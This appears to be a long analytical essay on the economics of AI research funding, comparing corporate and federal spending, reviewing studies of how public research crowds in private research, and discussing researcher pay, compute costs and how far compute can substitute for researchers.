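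Commitments to future purchases are easily confused with current spending. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases, mostly for computing and infrastructure, while its operating expenses in the third quarter totaled $17.5 billion. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had promised to pay cloud companies an estimated $665 billion over the years to 2030. Adding a laboratory's computing bill to the capital expenditure of the company that rents it the chips also counts some spending twice, because the rent pays for chips already included in that expenditure.

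### How the definition changes the ratio

With these figures, the gap between private and public money can look enormous or fairly modest.

| Private figure | Public figure | Private dollars per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in US AI companies, 2024: $109 billion | Federal AI research, 2024: $3.9 billion | 28 |
| AI capital expenditure, 2026: $700 billion | Federal AI research, 2025: $4.2 billion | 170 |
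| AI capital expenditure, 2026: $700 billion | Federal computing infrastructure, 2025: $1.9 billion | 370 |
| AI research by US companies, 2023: about $65 billion | Federal AI research, 2023: $3.1 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI's research, 2025: $19 billion | Federal AI research, 2025: $4.2 billion | 4.5 |

Research spending alone is the right basis for comparing who pays for the search for new methods, and companies spend about 21 times as much on it as the federal government. The ratio rises to 34 if the public total includes only federal programmes mainly about AI, which lowers the 2023 figure to $1.9 billion. A small amount of money is counted on both sides, because the federal government pays for about 4 per cent of the research that companies carry out.

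The ratio of corporate to federal spending on AI research has probably grown since 2023. OpenAI's 2025 research budget alone is more than a quarter of what all American companies spent on AI research in 2023, while the federal AI research budget rose by about a third, partly through reclassification. The ratio would be much lower for basic research, since companies spend most of their research money on development, but these statistics don't separate basic research from development for AI.

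Capital expenditure is the right figure for judging who will own the machines that train and run large models. It should be compared with government spending on computers, not research grants. The federal government budgeted about $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025 for high-performance computing facilities and their software, across all the sciences. That is $1 for every $370 of industry capital expenditure, a smaller public share than in the other comparisons.

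Private investment has no real public counterpart. It is useful for tracking investors' expectations from year to year, but dividing it by research grants compares money that companies have raised with money spent mostly by universities and public laboratories. Comparing the $109 billion of private investment with the $91.8 billion potential value of federal AI contracts would make the two look nearly equal, but contracts are better compared with company sales. The $7.2 billion that agencies committed over two and a half years is less than half of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

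### China and the other large economies

China publishes detailed research statistics, but the main totals do not separate AI from other fields. Its research spending rose 8.2 per cent in 2025 to 3.93 trillion yuan (about $585 billion), according to National Bureau of Statistics figures reported in ChinaTechNews' *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026). Companies accounted for 77.4 per cent, government institutes 11.6 per cent and universities 8.7 per cent. Basic research made up only about 7 per cent of the spending, though it grew faster than the rest.

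Public institutions therefore account for less of China's research spending than is commonly assumed, though the government may fund more of it than their share suggests. Chinese governments spent 1.32 trillion yuan on science and technology in 2025, while public institutes and universities together used only about 0.8 trillion for research. Some of the difference may have gone to companies, and some to activities that don't count as research.

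Converting yuan into dollars also understates how much research the money buys, because many things cost less in China. After adjusting for prices, Chinese research spending is roughly level with America's, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited by ChinaTechNews. But American AI companies have far more income to draw on. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

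Across the rich countries, government research budgets have fallen while company research spending has risen. Gibson (2026), in *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D*, reports OECD data showing that these government budgets fell by 2.7 per cent after inflation in 2025. They had fallen by 3.7 per cent in 2024 and are now below their 2020 level. The United States cut its budget by 7.8 per cent, one of the larger reductions, and Germany by 0.9 per cent. Research spending at 60 of the world's largest corporate funders rose by 5.6 per cent in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 13.9 per cent higher than a year earlier.

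These figures aren't specific to AI either, but the pattern by industry suggests that AI is behind much of the growth. In the first half of 2026, research spending rose by 23 per cent at software and computer-service companies and 20 per cent at makers of computer hardware and electronics. It rose by only 2 per cent in the life sciences and fell at carmakers and aerospace firms. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, find that among listed American companies, all the growth in capital and research spending came from the largest firms that talk positively about AI.

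The OECD's budget figures leave out tax breaks for research, which grew from 6 per cent of OECD governments' support for research in 2000 to 18 per cent in 2024. Governments rarely decide which research these tax breaks fund, so companies now choose how to spend a larger share of public support.

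## How government and company research depend on each other

American companies spend roughly twenty times as much on AI research as the federal government does. If companies would do the government's share of the work anyway, public money only saves them the expense. But if they build on research that nobody else would pay for, cutting the public budget could slow down their own research too.

### Why companies underinvest in basic research

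A company pays the full cost of its research but rarely keeps the full benefit. Economists call the part that goes to others a spillover. Suppose a project costs $10 million and its results would be worth $50 million in total, but only $8 million to the company. The company would lose $2 million, so it will turn the project down even though the results are worth five times what they cost.

Richard Nelson described this problem in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). The problem is worst for basic research, because nobody can predict which industry will find the results useful, and they may not be used for decades. Nelson expected companies with many different products to do the most basic research, since they have the best chance of profiting from unexpected results.

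Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that companies can't easily solve the problem by selling their discoveries. Buyers can't judge what an idea is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Patents and secrecy help the inventor, but they exclude people who could have used the knowledge at no extra cost.

Companies behave roughly as this theory predicts. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) examined 800,000 scientific publications by companies and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when rivals used it. Arora and colleagues expect companies to spend a smaller share of their research and development budgets on research if they become more worried about rivals.

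Google's competitors benefited from its work on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had started to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. So far, AI companies have responded to these spillovers more by limiting what they publish than by cutting research.

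Nautilus' *The Public Cost of Private Science* proposes making companies share some of their research because much of it builds on publicly funded work. The essay concedes that this might weaken companies' incentive to do the research.

### Why AI companies fund research anyway

Secrecy is easier in AI than in many industries. A pharmaceutical company's rivals can buy its pills and analyse the molecule, but customers use an AI model over the internet without seeing how it works. Secrets still don't last long. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced a model that reasoned at length before answering, but didn't explain in detail how it had trained it. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a method that achieved similar results.

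A very large company can recover the cost of research even if rivals copy the result within a few months. A discovery that cut Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure by one per cent would save about $100 million in a single quarter, which could pay for a large research project. The same discovery would save a start-up with a quarterly bill of $10 million only $100,000.

Companies also do research so that they can use other people's discoveries sooner. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi (2023), in *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science*, found that companies gain little on average from using public science, especially in crowded fields, because their rivals can read the same papers. The first company to use a result gains more, and companies that take part in scientific research are much more likely to be first.

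These motives favour research that makes a company's own models better or cheaper over work that benefits everyone about equally. CSIS gives cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) as examples of the second kind. AI companies do pay for some research in all three areas, partly to improve their own products. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that they will do too little of this research.

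### How public research reaches companies

Published ideas are the easiest channel to trace. SSTI, an American innovation policy organisation, describes an analysis of 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4 per cent led directly to patents, mostly for hospitals and universities, but about 31 per cent produced research that was cited in companies' patents.

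People often can't use an idea just from reading about it. Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) gives the example of Thomas Keller, a chef who published the recipes of his restaurant, the French Laundry, without putting it out of business. Ideas often spread only when the people who understand them change jobs.

Many AI researchers have changed jobs. In 2013 Google hired Geoffrey Hinton and two students by buying the small company the three had just founded. The students had won an image-recognition contest the year before. Public grants help universities train many such people, so a company that hires a new PhD benefits from training it didn't pay for. In the United States, this hiring also depends on immigration rules. Temporary visa holders made up around half of the 2024 doctoral graduates in computer science and mathematics who had definite plans, according to *Science*,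 a report to the President (Kratsios, 2026).

Companies also use datasets that they could hardly have created alone. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures used in the 2012 contest. Their 2009 paper credits the NSF as well as Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank. Scientists had built up this database over five decades, largely with public money.

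Governments can also support research by buying its products early. In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, at about $50 each. By 1968 the average price had fallen to about $2.30, and other customers were buying most of the circuits. AI companies today depend much less on government customers. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave four of them, including Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged nearly $200 million per day.

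### Who paid for the transformer

The transformer's central component is attention, a calculation that sets how much weight the model gives each word in a text when it processes another word. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced an early version for machine translation in 2014, working mainly at the University of Montreal. In their paper, they credited several Canadian research funders, two computing networks that served Canadian universities, and a German company.

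In 2017, translation models processed words one after another. That year eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, built a model almost entirely out of attention, which let chips process all the words of a training sentence at once. Google paid for the work and trained the larger version of the model in three and a half days on eight chips. The researchers tested the model on a public translation contest, whose training data included proceedings of the European Parliament.

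Attention compares every word with every other, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. Programs used to write the full table of results to the chip's main memory and read it back, which often took longer than the calculation. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which works through the table in small blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory. It gives the same results and trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as existing software.

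The NSF, the NIH, the US Army and Navy, and many companies helped pay for FlashAttention. Less than a year after FlashAttention was released, the developers of PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use, had built it in. In 2024 Dao published a faster version with researchers from Nvidia, Meta and other companies.

This history shows that public money contributed to the transformer, but it doesn't establish that the money was necessary. Google had its own translation researchers, who might have discovered attention a year or two later. To find out what public funding adds, economists have to look at what happens when it changes.

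### What happens when public funding changes

Public research crowds in private research if it leads companies to spend more of their own money, and crowds it out if it leads them to spend less. This effect is hard to measure because governments and companies tend to favour the same promising fields, so both budgets can rise together even if neither affects the other. The best studies therefore look for changes in public funding that have little to do with how promising a field is.

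In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) used chance differences in NIH funding to estimate its effect on patenting by private companies. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of their scores until the money runs out, so applications just above and just below the cut-off are almost equally good. A research area that happens to have more applications just above the cut-off gets extra money. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 additional patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

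Azoulay and colleagues also counted company patents in the same area that did not build directly on NIH research. The total number of patents rose, which would not have happened if the grants had only replaced work that companies were going to do anyway.

Military budgets offer another way to separate cause and effect, because they depend more on politics and wars than on an industry's commercial prospects. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence research to study industries across the OECD and companies in France. They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money on research. In an industry where the government pays for $1 billion of research and companies pay for $5 billion, an extra $100 million from the government would lead companies to spend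 another $250 million to $300 million.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied how government research spending affects business productivity across the American economy. They examined all the major changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, and adjusted for other influences to isolate changes that businesses had not expected. When increases in non-defence budgets raised the government's accumulated stock of research by one per cent, business productivity (how much companies produce with a given amount of labour and equipment) eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent. The effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years.

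Part of that gain came from roads, schools and other infrastructure that state and local governments built after the same budget increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that, without this part, one per cent more non-defence research raises productivity by about 0.06 per cent. The stock of such research averaged 3.9 per cent of a year's national output, so adding one per cent to it costs about 0.04 per cent of output once and brings in 0.06 per cent every year for as long as the knowledge stays useful. That is a return of roughly 150 per cent a year, and their own estimates range from 140 to 210 per cent. They credit non-defence public research with at least a fifth of the growth in American business productivity since the war.

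These increases raised companies' own research spending only slightly, so most of the gain probably came from companies using public research rather than from crowding in.

Moretti and colleagues found that defence research raised productivity, but Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear gain. In their data, companies' own research spending rose after defence increases but later fell back. One possible reason for the disagreement is that an industry with new defence money can hire engineers away from other industries. A comparison between industries would show the gain but could miss the loss elsewhere. Fieldhouse and Mertens's defence estimates are also very imprecise, and the two acknowledge that the benefits may take more than 15 years to appear.

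*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence against a general crowding-in effect. The study used changes in agencies' research budgets that came from the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees in charge of them. New knowledge from universities had little or no effect on its own on established companies, which do more than three-quarters of business research. These companies responded only when university science reached them as inventions or PhD scientists. The scientists made them more innovative, but the inventions replaced some of the companies' own research, perhaps because start-ups bring the inventions to market and compete with the older firms.

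This does not necessarily contradict the results from medicine. Azoulay and colleagues counted patents by all private companies, including start-ups, in an industry that relies heavily on science, while Arora and colleagues looked at established firms in many industries. Public research could lead to more innovation overall even while large companies do less research of their own.

### How far these results apply to AI

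None of these studies measures AI separately. The Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate is based mostly on funding for NASA and the NIH. Patents are also a poorer measure of progress in AI than in other fields, because AI companies rely more on secrecy.

Public money also makes up a much smaller part of funding for AI research than for medical research, where the NIH alone provided 28 per cent of the American total in 2008. A 10 per cent increase in federal funding for AI research would be about $400 million, well under one per cent of what companies already spend. Such an increase could have a high return per dollar, particularly if it paid for work that companies neglect, without noticeably changing the overall pace of progress.

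A useful method can spread through AI in months, as FlashAttention did. The delay of 8 to 15 years is an average for the whole economy. If it applied to AI, public research would be almost irrelevant to the next few generations of models.

The importance of trained people probably carries over best, since AI companies compete hard for them. These studies don't measure an opposite effect, in which private money crowds out public research by drawing scientists away from universities. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. They found that students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them.

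### Industry's growing share and the shortage of academic compute

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented industry's rise in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023). Stanford University's yearly AI Index and Epoch AI have published newer figures.

| Companies' share of | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, by first job | 21% in 2004 | about 70% in 2020 | Ahmed and colleagues |
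| Papers at leading AI conferences, including joint papers | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| The largest AI models | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Notable new AI models | about 60% in 2023 | nearly 90% in 2024 | AI Index |
| Computing power of known AI supercomputers | 40% in 2019 | 80% in 2025 | Epoch AI |

Companies dominate computing power and finished models much more than published research. According to the 2025 AI Index, universities still produced more of each recent year's hundred most-cited AI papers than companies did. However, publication counts understate what companies know, because companies keep so much of it secret. Lists of notable models understate what universities contribute, since a university project that tests an idea on a small model rarely qualifies.

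Companies have far more computing power than universities. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Stanford's language research group had 68 graphics chips for all its work, while Meta planned to buy 350,000. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power three out of five or lower, and typical projects ran on one to eight chips for a few days.

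Khandelwal and colleagues also calculated that academics with four newer chips could retrain a language model with a billion adjustable numbers in 18 days. Its creators had used 64 chips for three days. Four chips are enough to test many ideas, but not to find out whether those ideas work in models hundreds of times larger.

Governments have tried to help by sharing computers. In 2023 a US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power, data and software, and estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF started a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and several companies. Nvidia offered $30 million in support and Microsoft offered $20 million in computing credits, so even the public alternative depended partly on company donations.

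In 2025 the NSF sought an organisation to run the permanent version, offering up to $35 million. The full proposal would have cost about $430 million a year, the amount Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

Other countries have built larger public computers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced AI chips. In 2022 more than a thousand volunteers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model about the size of GPT-3, which was then two years old. Public computers can let people outside the leading companies study large models, but matching those companies would require far larger budgets.

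### The dispute over a larger private role

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that American science needs reform more than it needs money. "More money has not meant more scientific discovery", he told the National Academy of Sciences in May 2025, according to the Dallas Express. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences* (Kratsios, 2025), he gave medicine as an example of diminishing returns, saying that biomedical research budgets have soared since the 1990s but approvals of new drugs have not risen.

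His 2026 report argues for a larger private role. Companies now spend more than three times as much on research and development as government and universities together. Their basic research has grown quickly and is now comparable in size to that of universities. The transistor and the transformer both came from company laboratories.

Kratsios contrasts this with a federal system in which scientists spend nearly half their funded research time on paperwork and some grants take almost two years from application to award. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he thinks even the typical one-year wait for an NSF grant is too long for a field that moves as fast as AI.

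Kratsios does not want to leave basic research to companies. The report says that government must keep supporting it, but recommends faster grants, more support for individual scientists and new kinds of research organisations. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, takes a similar view. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Babin*, he said that Congress should judge the research budget by its priorities rather than its size.

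Cole Donovan, a former official in the same White House office who now works for the campaign group Stand Up for Science, considers the evidence for a slowdown weak (*What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, 2026). Even if science has slowed, it did so while business was taking over most of the funding. Business now pays for a third of even basic research, up from 19 per cent in 2000.

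He adds that companies fund early research mainly where it fits their business, as in AI and quantum computing. They would have had little reason to study the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, before anyone knew it would lead to obesity treatments.

Donovan (2026) had already attacked the administration's record in July, in *OSTP Vision for Science is a ‘Golden Age’ for Corporations*. He objects that the Energy Department is paying for the Genesis Mission, its programme for AI-driven science, by taking money from existing projects. He also cites figures from the Association of American Universities showing that PhD applications from domestic students rose by 3 per cent between 2025 and 2026, but admissions fell by 13 per cent for domestic students and 17 per cent for foreign ones.

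Flat drug approvals are a weak argument for giving companies a larger role, because companies already carry out most of the late-stage work that leads to approvals. They also funded about 59 per cent of American medical research in 2008, twice the NIH's share. If medical research has become less productive, private research has too. Flat approvals also don't show that the extra money achieved nothing, because there might have been fewer approvals without it. Two studies, one by Azoulay and colleagues and one by Fieldhouse and Mertens, tried to measure the difference that funding makes, and both found substantial benefits from public funding.

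Donovan's point about timing is not very strong either. Most company R&D spending goes to development, and business still funds only a third of basic research, so a decline in fundamental discoveries could have come mainly from publicly funded research. His description of federal priorities also partly supports Kratsios. Less than a tenth of the work in the government's own laboratories is basic research, and about three-quarters is development, mostly for the military.

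In *US Science System Needs Reform, Not Arbitrary Funding Cuts* (2026), ITIF accepts that American innovation has become less productive but expects the Trump administration's policies to make this worse. By May 2025 the administration had cancelled more than $1.5 billion in research grants affecting colleges and universities, and it later proposed giving political appointees more power over which projects get funding.

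Companies would probably replace some kinds of lost public research more readily than others. Arora and colleagues report that university inventions displace some corporate research, so companies might do more of their own if universities produced fewer inventions. Companies have much less reason to replace lost scientific training, because a researcher they train can leave for a rival. A PhD in the United States usually takes five or six years, so companies wouldn't feel most of the effect of the smaller 2026 intake of PhD students until after 2030.

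## From a research budget to researchers and experiments

OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, according to Zitron. That is about 2.5 times as much money, but how much more research it paid for depends on how salaries and compute prices changed.

### Adjusting spending for prices

Spending on any input is its price multiplied by its quantity, so growth in spending is growth in price plus growth in quantity. For a whole research budget, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this as:

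growth in research effort = growth in research spending − growth in input prices

Someone who knows the quantities but not the prices can get the same answer from an average, in which each input counts according to its share of spending:

growth in research effort = (researchers' share × growth in researchers) + (compute's share × growth in compute)

Spending shares are the right weights if the laboratory spends its money well. The last dollar spent on compute then produces as much research as the last dollar spent on salaries, since otherwise managers would move money from one to the other. In a laboratory that spends 60 per cent of its budget on compute, one per cent more compute adds 0.6 per cent to research effort. If managers misjudge what they need, the shares reflect their mistaken beliefs and may be the wrong weights.

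Both formulas are exact for growth rates in logarithms and nearly exact for changes of a few per cent. Larger changes require dividing by the factor by which prices changed, instead of subtracting the percentage change. Suppose a laboratory doubles its budget while salaries rise by 25 per cent and compute becomes 30 per cent cheaper. In both years, it spends 40 per cent of its budget on researchers and 60 per cent on compute.

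| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $100 million | $200 million | × 2 |
| Pay per researcher | $400,000 | $500,000 | × 1.25 |
| Researchers | 100 | 160 | × 1.6 |
| Price of a unit of compute | $100 | $70 | × 0.7 |
| Units of compute | 600,000 | 1.71 million | × 2.86 |

Overall, input prices change by a factor of 1.25^0.4 × 0.7^0.6, or 0.88. Dividing the doubled budget by 0.88 gives 2.27 times the research effort. Combining the input quantities gives the same result, since 1.6^0.4 × 2.86^0.6 is also 2.27.

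If salaries had doubled instead, the laboratory could not have hired anyone, but cheaper compute would still have increased its research effort by 88 per cent. A laboratory that spent 80 per cent of its budget on salaries would have gained only 23 per cent from the same doubling. How much research a bigger budget buys therefore depends on what the laboratory spends it on.

### What AI companies buy

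Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. The estimate starts from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the cost of the research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Three years would make the total $6 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

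Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to experimental compute in a broad sense, which includes trials at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never released. The $500 million figure is less certain than the $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, one of the released models, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives a cost of $130 million for that model alone, and the high ones give $1.2 billion.

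One company's spending in one year might have been unusual, but there is also data from two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose what they spent on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these disclosures with estimates of what it cost to train the companies' released models.

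| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Final runs accounted for a minority of spending at all three companies, but MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this explanation, as Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with the Claude models to train its own. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's high figure also depends heavily on its video models, whose training costs are very uncertain. Without those models' final runs, its share would be about 12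 per cent. Excluding the experiments behind them as well would raise it somewhat.

These are shares of spending, not of computation. Chips sit idle more often during research, while people wait between runs or look for errors, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

Staff are the other large expense. Epoch AI has broken down the total spending of three developers, including what they spend on serving customers.

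| Company | Total expenses | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30%, with other expenses | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' own accounts. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of projections made near the end of the year, but a later filing roughly supports them. The projections imply $6.8 billion for all compute in 2025, and Sacra, a company that researches private firms, gives $4.4 billion for the first nine months. That leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible for a company growing so fast.

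Compute would make up 59 per cent of Anthropic's research budget even if all its staff and other expenses were counted as research. The estimated $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 was 64 per cent of its audited research spending that year. R&D World reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said the cost of compute for his own team is "far beyond the costs of the employees".

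Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the workforce at leading AI companies also grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. These estimates include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and they are uncertain. Press reports and market research firms have given headcounts for OpenAI that differ by about a factor of two.

We can roughly estimate growth in research effort from the growth in researchers and compute. Suppose researchers account for a third of research spending and compute for two-thirds. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the leading companies' research compute grew at that rate while their research staff doubled each year, their research effort grew 2.8-fold a year. If staff tripled each year, effort grew 3.2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues settle on a threefold increase. The calculation leaves out a third input,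 the work of AI systems themselves. Companies have recently begun to use it much more, but nobody has published its share of spending.

The estimate from spending is less certain because it depends on prices. Given OpenAI's 2.5-fold increase in spending in 2025 and the 64 per cent share for compute, the company's research effort grew 2.8-fold if compute became 30 per cent cheaper and salaries rose by 25 per cent. It grew only 1.9-fold if compute prices didn't change and salaries doubled. Both cases are hypothetical, but nothing in the published accounts rules out either.

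### When extra money goes into pay

A government or company that wants more research this year has to hire existing scientists, because training new ones takes years. Employers therefore mostly bid against each other. Suppose salaries are the only expense, and raising pay by 1 per cent attracts 0.5 per cent more researchers. A 10 per cent larger budget then raises pay by 6.6 per cent and the number of researchers by 3.2 per cent.

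Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in US survey data on scientists' pay. Most research spending at the time went on salaries. When the federal government spent more on research, pay rose significantly, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others whose work mattered to defence. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, which would mean that between a quarter and a third of the apparent extra research was higher pay.

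Employers who receive no public money have to match the higher pay to keep their staff, so each dollar they spend buys less research. Spending statistics can hide this form of crowding out, because a company that pays more for the same scientists appears to be increasing its research. Moretti and colleagues found crowding in, which could in principle have reflected only higher pay. But they checked pay and employment and found that companies had hired more research staff as well as spending more.

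Between 1998 and 2003 Congress nearly doubled the NIH's budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the results in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008). The budget rose by 93 per cent in dollars, but by 66 per cent when adjusted by the price index for medical research. The prices of what the NIH buys therefore rose by about 16 per cent in those five years, while US consumer prices rose by about 13 per cent.

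So a fairly small part of the money went to higher input prices. One reason is that laboratories expanded by hiring graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD), many of them from abroad, whose numbers could grow much faster than those of senior scientists. Yet the extra effort didn't bring an obvious surge in results. The number of biomedical papers American laboratories published each year kept rising about as steadily as before the doubling.

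Freeman and Van Reenen think a slower build-up would have achieved more. The cost of expansion tends to rise more than proportionately with its speed. If the cost of absorbing new staff rises with the square of the number hired in a year, absorbing 200 people in one year costs twice as much as absorbing 100 a year for two years.

The worst problems came when the growth stopped. Between 2004 and 2007 the NIH's budget fell by 6.6 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices, or by 10.9 per cent after adjusting for the cost of medical research. Many of the young scientists who had trained during the boom then competed for fewer new grants. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for every award, which took up time they could have spent on research.

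AI companies have competed mainly for a small number of people with rare experience. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior roles came with offers of that kind. Weeks later the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) reported that stock payments to employees were among OpenAI's largest expenses in the first half of 2025.

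At $2 an hour for an advanced chip, roughly the market price in 2024, $250 million would rent about 3,600 chips for four years. An offer that large can still make sense for a company with a huge computing bill. If a researcher's judgement about which experiments to run makes $5 billion of yearly research compute 1.25 per cent more productive, the gain is worth $62.5 million a year, which equals the yearly cost of the offer. Growing compute budgets therefore push up the pay of the people who direct them.

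Hiring from rivals changes much less for the field as a whole. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta's research effort rises and OpenAI's falls, and the main lasting effect on the field is that researchers everywhere become more expensive. Total research may rise somewhat if people move to where they have more compute, and high pay should eventually draw more students and scientists into AI. But AI companies compete for experienced specialists, whereas the NIH could fill its laboratories with trainees, so more of each extra dollar AI companies spend on salaries should go to raising pay rather than adding researchers.

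However, salaries make up a smaller share of an AI company's research budget than of the budgets Goolsbee studied. If salaries are a third of spending, a 50 per cent pay rise raises the cost of research by only about 14 per cent, and cheaper compute can easily outweigh that.

Compute doesn't always get cheaper for the buyer, though. Axios reported in April 2026 that better chips and software were rapidly cutting the cost of computing, but that the industry still couldn't buy enough to meet demand. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts show what such a shortage can cost. They made up $5 billion of the $9.9 billion that the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If they cost 50 per cent more than long-term contracts (the real figure isn't public), Anthropic could have bought the same compute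 for $8.2 billion. The other $1.7 billion would have raised its suppliers' income without buying any more compute, much as a pay rise for scientists can raise their income without buying more research.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

A laboratory's ability to make up for a shortage of researchers with more chips, or the reverse, depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. This elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its compute per researcher when researchers become one per cent more expensive relative to compute.

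If the elasticity is 1 and wages double relative to the price of compute, the laboratory uses twice as much compute per researcher and still spends the same share of its budget on each, as in the example of the two-year budget. If the elasticity is above 1, the laboratory shifts its spending towards whichever input has become cheaper, and economists call the inputs substitutes. If it is below 1, they call them complements. At zero, the laboratory needs the two in a fixed ratio whatever they cost, just as a carmaker needs one steering wheel per car.

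The elasticity matters most when one input grows far more than the other. The table below shows how much research effort rises if a laboratory adds researchers but no compute, assuming both inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | × 1.47 | × 4.6 | × 35 |
| 1 | × 1.41 | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| 0.89 | × 1.40 | × 2.9 | × 7.3 |
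| 0 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

The top three rows hardly differ for a doubling of staff, but they differ a lot for a hundredfold increase. No company could achieve that increase by hiring people, but it might be possible with AI systems as researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure this elasticity for AI research. They collected yearly figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, so changes in these companies' mix of chips and staff should show how easily one can replace the other.

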